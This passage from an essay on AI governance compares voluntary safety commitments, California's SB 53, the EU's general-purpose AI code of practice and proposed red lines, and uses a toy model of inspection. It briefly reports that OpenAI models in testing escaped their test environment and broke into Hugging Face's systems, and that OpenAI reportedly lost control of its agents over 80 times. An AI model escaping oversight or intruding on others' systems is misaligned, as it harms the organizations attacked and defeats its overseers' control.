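| Be precise | The trust and safety team can delay the release of any new model by up to 30 days. Only the chief executive can overrule it, and only in writing. |
| Fit the adopter | This applies to companies that release their own models. Companies that build products on other companies' models promise instead to report serious misuse to the developer within a week. |
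| Let the public check | Six months after signing, and every year after that, the company publishes how many releases the team reviewed and delayed, how often the chief executive overruled it, and what powers it had before the company signed. |

The precise version is much harder to satisfy with something the company already does. But a company can still follow its wording and miss its purpose, for instance by appointing a head of trust and safety who never objects to anything. The 30 days could also be too short for a dangerous model and unnecessary for a minor update. Companies may also refuse to sign a promise this specific, and the word "generally" may have been one of the concessions needed to get 16 signatures.

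Tailoring commitments to different kinds of company avoids including ones that make little sense for a company's business. Wang and colleagues give the example of protecting model weights, which the White House list included even for companies that largely don't develop models. A targeted list could replace that commitment with one that suits what those companies do. The document would be longer, since eight commitments written separately for three kinds of company could become 24, though each company would still have only eight to follow. Some companies also do several of these things at once, so Wang and colleagues suggest that some commitments name a specific company. A company could then bargain over its own terms, and outsiders would find it harder to compare companies.

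The last line of the table matters most for steering, because reporting what powers the team had before the company signed gives outsiders a baseline for judging whether the promise changed anything. Few of the frameworks in use provide one. More specific and checkable commitments are at least practical, since Wang and colleagues note that a separate set of White House commitments from 2024, on image-based sexual abuse, adopted some of their recommendations.

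However, a report that a company writes about itself is only partly an outside check. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a new California law that creates government-approved independent auditors for AI. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a court can take an audit into account, though the audit doesn't decide the case. Another law will set up a registry of AI auditors in 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited, so the companies with the most to hide can avoid audits. In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to recommend whether to make independent checks mandatory and whether to place auditors inside companies.

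### California's fines for broken promises

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes part of a company's own list legally binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of the framework, so a company can't make up for breaking one promise by keeping another.

But companies write their own frameworks, so the law gives them a reason to keep their promises and another to make them vague. Skipping a test could lead to a fine if the framework commits the company to testing a model every three months, but it probably breaks no promise if the framework says the company "may" test the model. Stelling and colleagues point out that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify.

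The threat of penalties also affected what the law required. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test their most powerful models, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down quickly. The governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 was narrower, and Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened it further after the technology industry lobbied them. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

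In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group made the first accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The dispute shows how hard it is to establish a violation when the company also decides what its framework means.

The bigger test of California's SB 53 came in July, when OpenAI models still in testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident fell outside the law's rules on disclosure and enforcement, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to extend it to models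 in training and testing. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers the gap a mistake. A narrow law can have the same weakness as a short list of goals, because its fines apply only to what its drafters thought to include.

California sued OpenAI anyway in November, under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues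 OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

If the state wins, a company could face penalties for breaking a safety promise even when no AI law covers that promise. This would make existing voluntary commitments more binding, but it might also lead companies to promise less. Enforcing a promise also depends on being able to check whether the company kept it. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, even a state government with legal powers has had trouble finding out what happened.

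### Europe's voluntary code with a law behind it

The European Union combines a voluntary list with mandatory rules. Its AI Act sets legal duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet those duties. It has one chapter on transparency, one on copyright and one on safety and security. The last is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

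Companies can decline to sign, but they must still obey the law and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, show in some other way that they comply. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

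The table is based on the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as of September 2026.

| What they signed | Companies | How they show that they comply |
|---|---|---|
| The whole code | 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | By following the code |
| Only the safety and security chapter | xAI | By following the code on safety, and by other means on transparency and copyright |
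| Nothing | Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others | By other means, for any model the law covers |

xAI's decision is a clear case of selective adoption, though perhaps not the expected one. The company accepted the chapter on severe risks and rejected the other two. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes it calling the copyright rules "clearly over-reach". For a company that trains models on large amounts of other people's text and images, copyright may well be the more expensive subject. On an optional list, xAI could have skipped it. Under the AI Act, it only gave up the easiest way of showing that it complies.

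The EU's penalties can be much larger than California's. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Reaching a similar amount under SB 53 would take hundreds of separate violations.

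So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Companies with the most advanced models received extra questions about severe risks. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as September 1 and the number of companies as more than 30. On September 11 a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

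The AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organizations' systems. It had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. One likely problem is that the law mainly concerns models on the European market, and the OpenAI models were still in testing. Europe's rules may therefore have the same gap as California's.

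It is too early to tell whether the code has changed what developers do. Most of the largest signatories had already published safety frameworks, so signing may have been convenient. Unlike the White House commitments, though, the requests for information did make companies answer questions they could have ignored under a voluntary list.

### A few red lines

Some campaigners want a much shorter list, with only a few absolute prohibitions. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former officials and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement. The call left the choice of red lines to governments, though its organizers gave examples, such as putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without human approval.

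With less than a month left, governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement. Dozens of them adopted a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, but it did not mention risk.

A list of prohibitions leaves less room for cherry-picking, because breaking one counts as a failure however many others a government respects. But governments would choose the prohibitions, and they could choose convenient ones. Few governments want to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, so a ban would be worth having but might not change what anyone does. A ban on releasing models that greatly help people make biological weapons would restrict companies more, but would be much harder to write. Governments would have to define how much help is too much, decide which tests to use, and choose who runs them. A list of five prohibitions could easily need a hundred pages of rules, and much of its effect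 would depend on those rules.

### When a long list could steer more

A long list with these features could steer behavior more than a short list without them, but only if somebody can check enough of its items. The toy example can show roughly how many are enough.

As before, each item costs the adopter between 0 and 1. Suppose an inspector checks some items at random and fines the adopter 0.8 for each of those it has missed. The adopter completes an item whenever that costs less than the expected fine. If the inspector checks 10 of 169 items, the expected fine for missing any one of them is 0.8 × 10/169, or about 0.05, so the adopter completes only items that cost less than 0.05. The total cost of the completed items roughly measures how much the adopter has to change.

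| List | Items completed, on average | Total cost to the adopter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 items, no inspector, full credit for any three | 3 | 0.67 |
| 8 items, all checked | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| 169 items, 10 checked | 8 | 0.19 |
| 169 items, 19 checked | 15 | 0.68 |
| 169 items, all checked | 135 | 54 |

If an inspector can check everything, the long list requires far more change than either short one. If the inspector can check only 10 items, the long list requires less change than a short list that nobody checks. The adopter completes more items, but each requires very little change. In this example, the long list starts to require more change than the unchecked short one when the inspector can check 19 items, or about a ninth of the list.

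These numbers depend on the size of the fine, and the example leaves out any credit the adopter would get for completing items on the long list. A real inspector also wouldn't choose items at random. A regulator could check the most important items every year and the rest occasionally, which would rank the list without requiring agreement on the ranking. Adopters would probably work out which items were checked most often and neglect the others, but that may be better than letting them choose their own priorities.

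A little evidence from AI suggests that checking can make a long list work. The 100-item Foundation Model Transparency Index got companies to disclose more, even though the only penalty was a low score. The IMF's experience with its borrowers also shows that penalties don't guarantee compliance.

The European code is now the closest thing in AI to a long list with all of these features except ranking. More than 30 companies have had to answer the AI Office's questions, and the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test and evaluate models. The number of answers the Office can verify will probably matter more than the number of questions it asked.
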